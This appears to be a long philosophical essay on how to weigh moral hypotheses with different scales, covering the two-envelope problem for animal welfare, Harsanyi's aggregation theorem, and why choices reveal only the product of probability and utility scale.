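Brian Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, compares the problem to a puzzle about two envelopes, one of which contains twice as much money as the other. You pick one. The other seems equally likely to hold half or twice as much, which averages to 1.25 times what you have, so you should apparently switch and then, by the same reasoning, switch back.

In Tomasik's version, you can spare either one human or two elephants some pain. You give 50% probability to the view that every animal counts equally and 50% to the view that animals count in proportion to their number of neurons. Tomasik assumes for simplicity that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human. In units of one human's pain, helping the elephants is worth 2 on the first view and 1/2 on the second, an average of 1.25, which favors helping the elephants. In units of the two elephants'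 combined pain, helping the human is worth 1/2 on the first view and 2 on the second, which also averages to 1.25 but favors helping the human.

Tomasik thinks the puzzle can be solved when the uncertainty is factual. Suppose you care only about the number of neurons firing in certain pleasure centres. You know this number for one human and call it 1, and for two elephants it is equally likely to be 1/2 or 2. Creating two happy elephants then has an expected value of 1.25, compared with 1 for creating one happy human. The opposite calculation fails because it treats the elephants' total as fixed, when you actually know the human's.

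He argues that there is no such fact when the uncertainty is between two moral views, and that the scales are arbitrary. The averages are 1 for the human and 1.25 for the elephants, but multiplying *f*₁, the utility function of the view that favours the human, by 1,000 changes them to 500.5 and 251. He concludes that the problem cannot be resolved under moral uncertainty. He advises against averaging moral weights, for example by giving a chicken 0.38 of a human's weight because 2/3 and 1/10 seem equally likely. He prefers to imagine a parliament in which supporters of each view bargain over how to divide resources.

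Tomasik also quotes a 2013 example by AlexMennen that doesn't involve morality. Someone ranks three outcomes as best, middle and worst. They think the difference in value between the worst and best outcomes is equally likely to be two or ten times the difference between the worst and middle ones. They must choose between the middle outcome and a gamble with a 20% chance of the best outcome and an 80% chance of the worst. If the worst outcome is worth 0 and the middle one 1, the gamble has an expected value of 1.2, so it is better than the middle outcome. If the worst is worth 0 and the best 1, the middle outcome has an expected value of 0.3 and the gamble only 0.2. Compared with the second convention, the first multiplies the values under the two hypotheses by 2 and 10, which has the same effect as changing their weights from equal to 1/6 and 5/6.

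Tomasik's rescaling leaves open whether something beyond the preference relations and their probabilities could settle the choice. If theories come in amplified versions, *f*₁ and 1,000 × *f*₁ may represent the same preferences but belong to different theories, and an agent can have different credences in those theories.

### One's own experience as the unit

Michael St. Jules replies to Tomasik in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*. He had been very sceptical of such comparisons, but came to think that humans comparing themselves with other animals should use human welfare as the unit. He credits Derek Shiller and Adam Shriver with the idea of treating the question as uncertainty relative to what we experience directly.

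The choice of unit can change which option is better. St. Jules takes an example from Holden Karnofsky, in which a chicken's interests are equally likely to count for 1% of a human's or for nothing. In human units, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a human on average, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 humans, but helping 100,000 is worse. In chicken units, a human is worth either 100 chickens or an astronomical number of them, so helping the humans is always better.

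St. Jules argues that we value our own experiences directly, before we have any theory of what produces them. Pain would matter no less to us if we learned that humans have 86 billion neurons rather than 100 billion. We don't know to what extent other animals have something like it, and he regards that as a factual question. He compares it to discovering that ice is water, which means there is more water in the world than we thought but doesn't change what water is. A chicken's welfare is a worse unit than our own because we understand it only by analogy with ours. It might also be zero, which would make every ratio with it in the denominator undefined.

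In terms of scales, he is arguing that the human scale doesn't vary with the answer to the question about chickens, which is the condition for averaging the ratio to be legitimate. His claim is plausible if pain is what matters and the only doubt is how much of it chickens feel. It is less convincing for someone who knows how chickens feel but is unsure whether brain size matters in itself.

A doubt also arises when a human and an alien each think the other's pain is equally likely to be half or twice as intense as their own. If each uses their own pain as the unit, the human should help an alien over a human, and the alien should do the reverse. This difference might be justified by their different evidence, since each feels only their own pain. But if intensities have a common unit, feeling one's own pain should usually change the odds. Suppose the human and alien intensities are equally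 likely to be 1 and 2 or 2 and 1. Both then have a mean of 1.5, but a human who discovers that theirs is 2 knows that the alien's is 1. If the human and alien started from the same prior, they can't both be right to keep the odds even whatever they feel, because that prior would have to be spread equally over infinitely many intensities, and no probability distribution can do that.

St. Jules concedes that the problem arises again within human welfare. If an unpleasant experience is equally likely to matter twice as much as a frustrated preference or half as much, then each is worth 1.25 of the other on average. He proposes doing the calculation separately with each such reference point as the unit, then settling disagreements between the results with a method that needs no common unit, such as a moral parliament.

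Some conclusions hold whatever the reference point. Suppose that, relative to a given reference point, a chicken's interests are at least half as likely to reach a hundredth of any level of importance as a human's are to reach that level. Then a chicken's mean importance, relative to that point, is at least 0.5% of a human's. If the condition holds for every reference point, so does the bound, and the agent doesn't have to choose a reference point.

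### The geometric mean

One possible repair is to replace the ordinary average of the ratios with their geometric mean. For two equally likely numbers, this is the square root of their product. In general, one averages the logarithms and exponentiates the result. The geometric mean of 4 and 1/4 is 1 whichever hypothesis supplies the unit, so both weights are 0.5 and the choice is B. The method also gives consistent results for three or more hypotheses, because logarithms turn ratios into differences, and the average of a sum of differences is the sum of their averages.

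But the geometric mean gives the wrong answer when there is a common unit. In the example where hypothesis 2 had a scale of 0.25 or 3.75, expected utility used the mean of 2 and chose B. The geometric mean of those scales is about 0.97, which gives hypothesis 2 a weight of 0.39 and makes A the best option. If we instead split hypothesis 2 into two hypotheses, each with a credence of 0.2 and a definite scale, their weights add up to 4/7 and B is the best option again. A decision shouldn't depend on whether we describe the same possibilities as one hypothesis with two possible scales or as two hypotheses with the same ranking. The rule of following the most probable theory had much the same fault.

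Things get worse if the scale might be zero, because a geometric mean is zero whenever any of the numbers is zero. Even a 1% chance that chickens don't matter would mean ignoring them entirely. Using the geometric mean removes the dependence on the unit, but the agent then no longer maximises expected utility over the utility functions it finds credible.

### Where a common unit could come from

Two theories might share a part that can serve as the unit for comparing them. Ross and Sepielli both suggested looking for options whose difference in value is the same on both theories. Sepielli proposed that if two theories agree on the ratio between two value differences, we may assume that they agree on the differences themselves.

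MacAskill and colleagues show that the test contradicts itself. Suppose two people aged 16 will each live nine more years if saved. Utilitarianism and prioritarianism agree that saving the second adds as much value as saving the first, so they pass the test. If the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length, saving one person is worth √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian and 9 to the utilitarian, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. If both people are 64 instead, the prioritarian difference is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, and one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian ones. The theories pass the test in both cases, but the exchange rate changes with the people's age.

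Christian Tarsney's version compares theories by the kinds of reason they share. A theory that values pleasure and beauty and another that values beauty and knowledge would, other things being equal, give beauty the same importance. This can go wrong with three theories. Suppose a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge on the first theory, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty on the second, and a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure on the third. If each good had the same importance in every theory, a unit of pleasure would be worth two units of pleasure. Tarsney replies that an agent with some credence in each of these theories must also have some belief that explains the discrepancy. MacAskill and colleagues think this assumes the comparisons it was supposed to explain.

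Ross also suggested inferring the relative scale from judgments about what someone uncertain between theories should do. If someone with 10% credence in one theory and 90% in its rival should still follow the first, then the difference in value between the options must be at least nine times as large on the first theory as on the second. MacAskill and colleagues object that this reverses the order of explanation. Someone with 20% credence in a strong duty to relieve extreme poverty may judge that they should donate, but they do so because the duty already seems weightier than what they would otherwise buy. The method is also of little use to an agent that doesn't know which choice would be right. It would have to average over several possible answers, which again requires a common unit.

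MacAskill and colleagues suggest that options have absolute amounts of choice-worthiness, as objects may have absolute amounts of mass, which can therefore be compared across theories. If such amounts exist, they supply the unit. The agent would still need credences about how large the amounts are on each theory, and those credences would need a finite mean.

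## Deriving a weighted sum from unanimity

So far, the weights have rested on the assumption that an agent should maximise an average of the candidate utility functions. It could instead follow its most probable hypothesis, for example, or the verdict of an imagined moral parliament. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives a reason for averaging. If the overall ranking satisfies the same four axioms as the hypotheses, and follows them wherever they all agree, it must rank options by a weighted sum of the candidate utility functions.

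### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, was writing about the members of a society. Suppose that each member's preference relation over lotteries satisfies the four axioms, and so does an overall ranking of what is better for the society. Suppose also that the overall ranking meets a unanimity condition. If every member ranks one lottery at least as high as another, so does the overall ranking, and if some member also ranks it strictly higher, so does the overall ranking. Then, whichever representatives *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on we choose for the members, there are positive numbers *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, and a constant *b*, such that the overall ranking maximises the expected value of

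*U*(*x*) = *a*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *a*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *b*

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with an example in which Ann and Bob each get a fruit. Both like bananas best and coconuts least, so we set the utility of a banana to 1 and of a coconut to 0 for each of them. On these scales, an apple is worth *a* to Ann and a strawberry is worth *s* to Bob. On the overall scale, bananas for both are worth 1 and coconuts for both are worth 0. We want to find the overall utility *x* of an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob.

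1. Compare two ways of using a fair coin. In the joint plan, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both a coconut. In the split plan, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both plans, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Neither has a preference between the plans, so by unanimity they are equally good overall.
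2. For Ann, an apple is exactly as good as a chance *a* of a banana and otherwise a coconut. If Bob gets a coconut regardless, he is indifferent, so the swap makes no difference overall. Let *w* be the overall utility of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob. An apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob is then worth *aw*. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob is worth *sv*, where *v* is the overall utility of a coconut for Ann and a banana for Bob.
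3. The joint plan has an expected utility of *x*/2 and the split plan (*aw* + *sv*)/2. They are equally good, so *x* = *aw* + *sv*.

The theorem also holds when everyone shares the same outcomes. Each lottery has a list of the members' expected utilities. By unanimity, two lotteries with the same list are equally good overall, so overall utility depends only on the list. Mixing two lotteries in some proportion averages both their lists and their overall utilities in that proportion. Only a weighted sum of the list's entries, plus a constant, behaves this way.

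Pivato explains in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* that the signs of the weights depend on how much unanimity we assume. If we require only that the overall ranking be indifferent whenever everyone is, weights can be negative. For example, the function *u*₁ − *u*₂ meets this requirement but treats every gain to the second member as a loss. The stronger condition stated above lets us choose weights that are all positive.

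### From people to hypotheses

The algebra also works for rankings that don't belong to people. In *Uncertain Values*, Riedener (2021) applies it to axiologies, which are theories about which outcomes are better than others. His options are lotteries over hypothesis-outcome pairs. For example, an option might have a one in four chance of the pair "hypothesis 2 is true and an animal suffers". Each option therefore includes the credences in the hypotheses, and its outcome can depend on which hypothesis is true. The unanimity condition applies to options with the same credences.

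Riedener's Basic Representation Theorem assumes that all the hypotheses and the overall ranking satisfy the four axioms, and that the overall ranking also satisfies unanimity. It follows that there is a function *u*(*i*, *x*), the utility of outcome *x* under hypothesis *i*, whose expected value reproduces the overall ranking. For each hypothesis *i*, the function also represents that hypothesis's own preference relation. The function is unique except that the whole of it can be multiplied by one positive number and increased or decreased by one constant.

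If we treat the pairs as outcomes, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives a function *u* whose expected value reproduces the overall ranking. Among options in which hypothesis *i* is certain, unanimity requires the overall ranking to match hypothesis *i*'s ranking, so the part of *u* that concerns hypothesis *i* must represent that ranking.

The expected value of *u* is its average over hypotheses, weighted by the agent's credences. The theorem shows that an agent whose overall ranking meets the conditions ranks options as though it had chosen particular scales. It doesn't determine which scales the agent should use, because any positive scales satisfy the conditions.

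This excludes several rules that look reasonable, such as being cautious about moral stakes. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. One outcome is worth 0 under hypothesis 1 and 31 under hypothesis 2, and the other is worth 30 under hypothesis 1 and 0 under hypothesis 2. In Riedener's example, the agent takes the square root of an option's expected value under each hypothesis and then averages the roots. The two outcomes score about 2.8 and 2.7, but a coin toss between them scores about 3.9. The agent would rather toss the coin than have either outcome for certain, which violates independence.

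An agent could take the square root of each outcome's value before calculating any expectation. This satisfies independence but violates unanimity. An agent certain of hypothesis 1 would then prefer a sure outcome worth 20 to an even chance of 10 or 31, even though the gamble is worth 20.5 under that hypothesis.

### When the weights are unique

Harsanyi's theorem guarantees that weights exist, but there may be more than one set of them, even after we fix the representatives. Pivato gives a condition that makes them unique up to a common factor. For each hypothesis, there must be two lotteries that it ranks differently but every other hypothesis ranks equally. The example with outcomes A, B and C meets this condition. Hypothesis 2 ranks B equally with a lottery with an 80% chance of C and a 20% chance of A, but hypothesis 1 ranks B higher. Hypothesis 1 ranks B equally with a lottery with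 a 60% chance of C and a 40% chance of A, but hypothesis 2 ranks B higher.

The condition fails if one utility function is an average of others, as in this case:

| Outcome | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| G | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under hypothesis 3, every utility is halfway between those under hypotheses 1 and 2. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the overall utilities of F and G are 0.5 and 0.4. Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give the same overall utilities, because a weight of 0.2 on hypothesis 3 has the same effect as an extra 0.1 on each of the others. Weights of 0, 0 and 1 also give these utilities. Weights that represent the agent's ranking can therefore include a zero for a hypothesis that the agent thinks might be true.

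This happens whenever there are many hypotheses and few outcomes. With *n* outcomes, a utility function contains *n* − 1 numbers once we set one outcome's utility to zero, so at most *n* − 1 hypotheses can meet Pivato's condition. Adding any third hypothesis to the example with A, B and C would make the weights ambiguous.

The ambiguity disappears if an option's outcome can depend on which hypothesis is true. Consider an option that gives E if hypothesis 3 is true and H otherwise. It is worth 0.2 with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, nothing with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and 1 with weights of 0, 0 and 1. To find the weight of hypothesis 3, we can compare this option with a lottery that gives E with probability *q* and H otherwise, whichever hypothesis is true. The lottery is worth *q* under all three hypotheses, so the weight is the value of *q* at which the agent is indifferent between the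 two.

As an example of such an option, Riedener imagines a button, built by a demon who knows the true axiology, that will benefit an animal if one theory is true and a human if another is. He admits that this is unnatural, but thinks an overall ranking should cover it because it is conceivable. Such options are ordinary for the agent in the loudness note, because it can plan to ask someone and act on the answer. The answer doesn't have to be fully reliable. Suppose it names the true hypothesis nine times in ten and each of the other two one time in twenty. A plan to take E if the answer is hypothesis 3, and H otherwise, is worth 0.22 with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, but 0.05 with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

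Riedener's theorem also requires a ranking of options that involve different credences. For example, the ranking must compare helping an animal when one theory is certain with helping it when another is, although no agent can choose between those options. These comparisons fix the floors of the utility functions as well as their scales, but the floors don't affect any real decision. This theorem assumes the credences, while another of Riedener's theorems derives them too.

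### Objections to unanimity

Egalitarians have a reason to reject unanimity among people. Riedener discusses a case from Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve in which we can either give Antonio and Leonore 20 units of good each or toss a coin that gives one of them 31 and the other 10. Each expects 20.5 from the toss, so each prefers it. But the toss will leave one much better off than the other, and someone who values equality might choose 20 each if they knew who would win. The same doubt applies to the first step of the fruit proof, because the joint plan gives either both people or neither the fruit they like, while the split plan always favours one.

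This objection doesn't apply to hypotheses. If 31 and 10 are two theories' evaluations of the same outcome, nobody is worse off than anybody else, and at most one of the theories is true. The only other reason Riedener finds to prefer 20 under both theories is a kind of caution that would lead an agent to act against a theory it is certain of.

People can also agree only because someone is mistaken. Felix is certain it will rain tomorrow and Mariane is certain it will snow, so both are happy to bet each other £100 on the weather, but they can't both be right to expect a gain. This kind of false agreement can't arise between axiologies, because the agent supplies the chances of each outcome under each theory.

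*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) reports a violation of unanimity that does involve moral theories. A small firefighting robot can save either a supply of insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. Act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, values the left room at 1 and the right at 0. A two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules where it has them and otherwise calculates consequences, values them at 4 and 3, so both theories favour the left room.

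The robot starts with credences of 0.6 and 0.4, but it has too little computing power to predict consequences well. Szabo and Modgil therefore divide the credence of any evaluation that relies on prediction by ten, and rescale the credences for each room to sum to one. Both evaluations of the left room rely on prediction, so its credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4. For the right room, the two-level theory uses a simple rule about saving lives, so only the other theory's credence is cut, and the credences become about 0.13 and 0.87. The weighted averages are 2.2 for the left room and 2.61 for the right, so the robot goes right, even though the left room is better according to both theories.

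Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of rules can produce such violations once context adjusts the credences for each action. They compare this to Simpson's paradox and don't regard it as a defect. In admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, for example, women had a higher admission rate than men in each department but a lower rate overall, because they applied more often to departments that admitted few people.

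However, the robot's choice depends on an arbitrary constant. If we add 1 to both of act utilitarianism's values, the theory's preferences stay the same, but the averages become 2.8 for the left room and 2.74 for the right, so the robot goes left. Constants cancel only if the agent uses the same credences for every option. Doubts about the robot's predictions, such as whether the insulin will be needed, also fit more naturally into the expected value that each theory assigns to saving it. The credences in the theories can then stay the same for both rooms, and unanimity holds.

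### Completeness and continuity

Riedener considers completeness the most doubtful axiom. Suppose neither a successful musician's life nor a successful lawyer's seems better than the other. If they were exactly equal, adding one more successful concert to the musician's life would make it better than the lawyer's. Many people think it wouldn't, so the two lives may not be precisely comparable. The same argument applies to comparisons between theories. If one theory values only beauty and another only welfare, it may be neither true nor false that a certain gain in beauty according to the first matters more than a certain gain in welfare according to the second.

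Riedener proves a version of his theorem that doesn't assume completeness. It yields a set of utility functions instead of one, and an option ranks at least as high as another overall only if it does so under every function in the set. Suppose, in the example with A, B and C, that the weight of hypothesis 2 can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. B is better than C at every permitted weight. But A is better than both at 0.4 and worse than both at 0.6, so the overall ranking doesn't rank A against either.

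Some philosophers deny that value can be compared across theories. If they are right, every weight between 0 and 1 is permissible, and the overall ranking leaves options unranked wherever the hypotheses disagree about them. Such a ranking still respects unanimity. The theorem therefore depends heavily on completeness, because an agent that can rank every pair of options must trade one hypothesis off against another at some rate.

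Continuity rules out a well-known rival to averaging. Philosophers call the rule of following one's most probable theory My Favourite Theory. The rule violates unanimity, because when the favourite theory is indifferent between two options, the agent is too, even if every other theory prefers the same one. An obvious repair is to let the other theories break ties. *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty* shows that the repaired rule violates continuity. Suppose the agent has credence 2/3 in hypothesis 1 and 1/3 in hypothesis 2, and there are three options:

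| Option | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| J | 1 | 1 |
| K | 1 | 0 |
| L | 0 | 0 |

The repaired rule ranks J above K, because hypothesis 2 breaks the tie under hypothesis 1, and K above L, because hypothesis 1 does. Continuity requires some mixture of J and L to be exactly as good as K. But hypothesis 1 ranks any mixture with a chance of L, even one in a million, below K, and the rule follows hypothesis 1 except when it ranks two options equally. A mixture with no chance of L is just J, which the rule ranks above K. The rule therefore violates continuity, because it effectively gives hypothesis 1 infinitely more weight than hypothesis 2, although hypothesis 1 is only twice as probable.

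A defender of My Favourite Theory could reject continuity. Some axiologies violate it, for example by holding that any gain in welfare outweighs any gain in beauty. Riedener finds such views implausible, at least if the world is finite, but thinks they deserve some credence. An agent certain of a theory that violates an axiom should presumably follow that theory, and the agent's overall ranking would then violate the axiom too. The argument for a weighted sum therefore applies only to uncertainty among hypotheses that satisfy the axioms.

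### What the sum measures

Harsanyi thought that his theorem supported utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by their total well-being. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the theorem adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and does not show that these measure well-being. Suppose Ann and Bob each rank lotteries by the expected square root of their own well-being. An overall ranking that adds up these square roots prefers a well-being of 16 for each (4 + 4 = 8) to 36 for Ann and none for Bob (6 + 0 = 6). The unequal outcome has more total well-being (36 against 32), so the overall ranking maximises a sum of utilities but isn't utilitarian. Weymark's *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005) says the objection rests on the claim that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory is ordinal, meaning that it concerns only the order of the options, whereas utilitarianism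 also depends on how large the differences between them are.

Harsanyi replied that Sen's distinction was a "camouflage operation" for people who were really utilitarians. Greaves gives him a better defence in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She argues that before decision theory existed, "well-being" didn't refer to one precise quantity among the several that would order a person's outcomes correctly, so Harsanyi was free to choose one. The remaining dispute is about what "well-being" means. She accepts a separate criticism, that he established at most a weighted sum, while utilitarianism gives everyone's well-being the same weight.

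The Sen–Weymark objection affects what the scales mean, but it doesn't change any decision for an agent unsure which hypothesis is correct, because the overall ranking is the same whatever its numbers measure. Under a moral theory, two outcomes could have values of 16 and 36 while lotteries are still ranked by the expected square root of value, so a difference in the theory's utilities would not be a difference in value. Riedener avoids this by defining differences in value as differences in the utilities his theorem supplies. Fallenstein and Stiennon don't need such a definition because they ask only for one weight per preference relation.

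The criticism that Greaves accepts matters less for hypotheses than for people. Ann and Bob will both live with the result, so each can demand to count as much as the other. Hypotheses are not owed equal weight, and one with a credence of 1% should normally get less than one with a credence of 60%, unless far more is at stake under the less probable one.

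## Why choices reveal only the product of probability and scale

A hypothesis can have a weight of 4/7 because the agent finds it likely, or because the agent finds it unlikely but gives it a large scale. If the agent maximises expected utility, even an observer who knew every choice it would ever make couldn't tell which explanation was correct. Economists found the same problem with ordinary uncertainty about facts, and call it the problem of state-dependent utility. Here, the hypotheses are the states of the world.

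Utility is state-dependent when the value of an outcome depends on which state holds. Economists who study insurance commonly assume that people's utility depends on their health, and Baccelli (2017) points out in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that this causes them no particular problem. State-dependence becomes a problem when someone tries to infer beliefs from choices.

### The factorisation

Suppose there are finitely many states, and an act *f* gives the outcome *f*(*s*) in state *s*. An agent with probabilities *p*(*s*) and utility functions *u*ₛ ranks acts by

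Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*ₛ(*f*(*s*))

Now pick any positive number *c*(*s*) for each state. Multiply the state's probability by *c*(*s*) and divide its utilities by *c*(*s*). The new probabilities may not sum to one, so divide them all by their total, *N*. The expected utility of *f* becomes

Σ [*p*(*s*)*c*(*s*)/*N*] × [*u*ₛ(*f*(*s*))/*c*(*s*)] = (1/*N*) × Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*ₛ(*f*(*s*))

Since *N* is the same for every act, the ranking of acts doesn't change. Only the product of a state's probability and the scale of its utilities affects choices, and we can split that product between the two however we like.

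Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, observes that we could assign the same uniform prior to all expected utility maximisers, however differently they behave, and account for the differences through their utilities.

The choices still reveal a good deal about the utilities. Every *c*(*s*) is positive, so rescaling doesn't change the order of outcomes within a state or the ratios of their utility differences. Baccelli concludes that choices essentially identify an agent's desires but leave its beliefs essentially unidentified. With hypotheses, we could work out how the agent thinks hypothesis 2 ranks lotteries by watching it choose between plans that differ only if hypothesis 2 is correct, but we couldn't work out its credence in hypothesis 2 from those choices.

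### Savage's constant outcomes

A theorem published by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954 seems to contradict this. Savage started from a preference relation over acts, with no probabilities given. He proved that if the relation satisfies certain axioms, exactly one probability distribution over states, together with a utility function on outcomes, reproduces it. This seems to justify inferring beliefs from bets. For example, someone who would rather have £100 if it rains than £100 if it stays dry presumably thinks rain is more likely.

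But the distribution is unique only if we use one utility function for all states, so that £100 is worth the same whether it is wet or dry. Two of Savage's axioms seem to guarantee this. The third requires, roughly, that a better outcome stays better whatever event occurs, and the fourth requires that bets reveal the same order of likelihood whatever the prizes.

Baccelli tests these axioms on a case that the game theorist Robert Aumann put to Savage in a letter. Mr Smith's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and we want to find out from his bets how likely he thinks it is to succeed. If she lives, a sum of money *x* has utility *x* for him. Baccelli considers four ways he might feel about money if she dies:

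| Mr Smith as a widower | Utility of *x* if she dies | What his bets show |
|---|---|---|
| Becomes cautious | √*x* | They violate the fourth axiom |
| Renounces wealth | −*x* | They violate the third axiom |
| Stops caring about anything | The same for every *x* | They satisfy every axiom, and Savage's method gives her death a probability of 0 |
| Enjoys everything half as much | *x*/2 | They satisfy every axiom, and Savage's method gives her death a probability of 1/3 |

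In the last two rows, Mr Smith actually thinks the probability of her death is 1/2. He violates the axioms if his preferences change with the state, but not if only their strength changes. Stricter axioms of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two descriptions of him, because both imply exactly the same bets. Edi Karni's *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* concludes that even if an agent's beliefs are probabilities, we can't test whether they are the ones Savage's method yields.

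### When the states are rankings

An agent choosing among A, B and C is like the Mr Smith who renounces wealth. A is the best outcome under hypothesis 1 and the worst under hypothesis 2, which violates the third axiom. No single utility function on A, B and C can represent the agent's preferences under both hypotheses.

We can get round this by changing the prizes. The top prize becomes "whichever outcome is best according to the correct hypothesis", which is A if hypothesis 1 is correct and C if hypothesis 2 is. The bottom prize becomes whichever outcome is worst according to the correct hypothesis. Every hypothesis prefers the top prize to the bottom one and ranks gambles between them in the same way. If we also assume that each prize is worth the same under every hypothesis, Savage's method gives each hypothesis a unique probability.

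That probability is the weight under one normalisation, which is a decision about which prizes to treat as constant. If we assumed instead that the gap between A and B is worth the same under both hypotheses, the method would give a different probability, and so a different weight.

When the states are weather and the prizes are money, we understand what it would mean for £100 to be worth the same in both states, and it is often roughly true. When the states are rankings of the outcomes, the corresponding assumption is that the best outcome under one ranking matters as much as the best outcome under another. This is an intertheoretic comparison, so we would already have to know the relative scale to use the method.

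### Two currencies

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that the choice of constant prize can matter even when all the prizes are money. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) outlines a simple version of their example with two currencies, here called crowns and florins. Tomorrow a florin will be worth either one crown (state 1) or two crowns (state 2). The agent is indifferent to risk and doesn't mind which currency it receives, as long as the amounts are equivalent at tomorrow's rate.

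Suppose the agent is indifferent between 100 crowns in state 1 and 100 crowns in state 2. If we treat a crown as the constant prize, the two states must be equally likely. But 100 crowns are worth 100 florins in state 1 and 50 florins in state 2, so the agent is also indifferent between 100 florins in state 1 and 50 florins in state 2. If we treat a florin as the constant prize, state 2 must be twice as likely as state 1.

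| Bet | Expected crowns, with probabilities 1/2 and 1/2 | Expected florins, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 crowns in state 1 (100 florins) | 50 | 33.3 |
| 100 crowns in state 2 (50 florins) | 50 | 33.3 |
| 200 crowns in state 2 (100 florins) | 100 | 66.7 |

The columns rank every bet the same way, and both descriptions satisfy Savage's axioms. Each has a unique probability distribution, given its currency. Changing the unit changes the probabilities here because the choices are fixed, whereas it changed the choice in the puzzle about elephants and humans, where the probabilities were fixed.

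### A bet on recovery

In that example, either currency could equally well be treated as the constant prize. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) gives an example in which the person betting has an obvious reason to value money differently in the two states. A man is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome and may recover within a year. His wife can buy insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. She is risk-neutral and is indifferent between buying and not buying.

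Write *p* for her probability that he recovers. Buying the insurance gains her $90,000 if he stays paralysed and loses her $10,000 if he recovers. If a dollar is worth *k* times as much to her when he is well as when he is not, her indifference means that

90,000 × (1 − *p*) = 10,000 × *k* × *p*

so the odds of recovery, *p*/(1 − *p*), are 9/*k*. Her decision about the insurance fits any of these beliefs:

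| Value of a dollar if he recovers, relative to if he doesn't | Her probability of recovery |
|---|---|
| Half | 0.95 |
| The same | 0.90 |
| Twice | 0.82 |
| Three times | 0.75 |
| Nine times | 0.50 |

Savage's method gives 0.90. But Tsakas supposes that she loves her husband and would enjoy money more if he were well, which makes 0.90 too high.

Paying the wife for an accurate forecast doesn't reveal her probability. Experimenters often use a quadratic scoring rule, which pays a fixed sum minus a penalty proportional to the squared error of the forecast. Someone indifferent to risk maximises their expected payment by reporting their true probability. But the wife cares about what the payment is worth to her, so she does best to multiply the odds she believes by *k*. If her true probability of recovery is 0.75 and *k* is 3, she turns odds of 3 to 1 into 9 to 1 and reports 0.90, which is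 the weight of recovery.

Any row of the table predicts her insurance purchases equally well, but Tsakas notes that we would need her actual belief to predict whether she will book a holiday for next summer. Savage recognised the difficulty and told Aumann that he was "willing to live with it" until something better turned up.

The wife's case is relatively easy because assuming that *k* is 1 gives us a default answer. Tsakas also considers a wife whose utility for *x* dollars is *x*² when her husband is well, so she enjoys risk, and *x* when he isn't, so she is indifferent to it. No rescaling turns one function into the other, so there is no default. An agent unsure between two different rankings of outcomes never has a default unless we redefine the prizes.

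### Risk-neutral probabilities

Financial economists work with products of this kind routinely. From market prices they can calculate what a promise of one dollar in a particular state costs today. Dividing each state's price by the total for all states gives numbers that sum to one, which they call risk-neutral probabilities. Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues (2015), in *Market-Based Probabilities*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, show that in equilibrium these equal

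*q*(*s*) = *p*(*s*) × *MU*(*s*) / Σ *p*(*t*) × *MU*(*t*)

where *p*(*s*) is households' own probability for state *s*, *MU*(*s*) is their marginal utility there (the value to them of one more dollar) and the sum runs over all states *t*. This is the formula for the weight, with marginal utility in place of scale.

Suppose households think there is a 10% chance of a serious flood next year, and a dollar would be worth three times as much to them after a flood. The products of probability and value are 0.3 for a flood and 0.9 for no flood, so the risk-neutral probability of a flood is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9) = 0.25. Ignoring interest, a contract that pays $1 after a flood costs 25 cents. Anyone who read that price as a forecast would put the chance of a flood at 25% instead of 10%.

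For deciding what to do about the flood, however, 0.25 is the right number. Suppose a barrier costs $150,000 whatever happens and would prevent $1 million of flood damage. At a probability of 10% it saves $100,000 on average and looks like a waste of money. At 25% it saves $250,000, so it is worth building. Expected utility agrees. The barrier gains $850,000 in the state with a product of 0.3, which comes to 255,000, and loses $150,000 in the state with a product of 0.9, which comes to 135,000. (This assumes that the barrier is too small to change what a dollar is worth in either state.)

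Feldman and colleagues therefore recommend that policymakers weigh costs and benefits by risk-neutral probabilities. They accept that these probabilities may forecast poorly, but reply that a standard forecast test puts no extra weight on the outcomes households most want to insure against. The rescaled distribution P′ in the loudness model can likewise be used to choose plans but not to make predictions.

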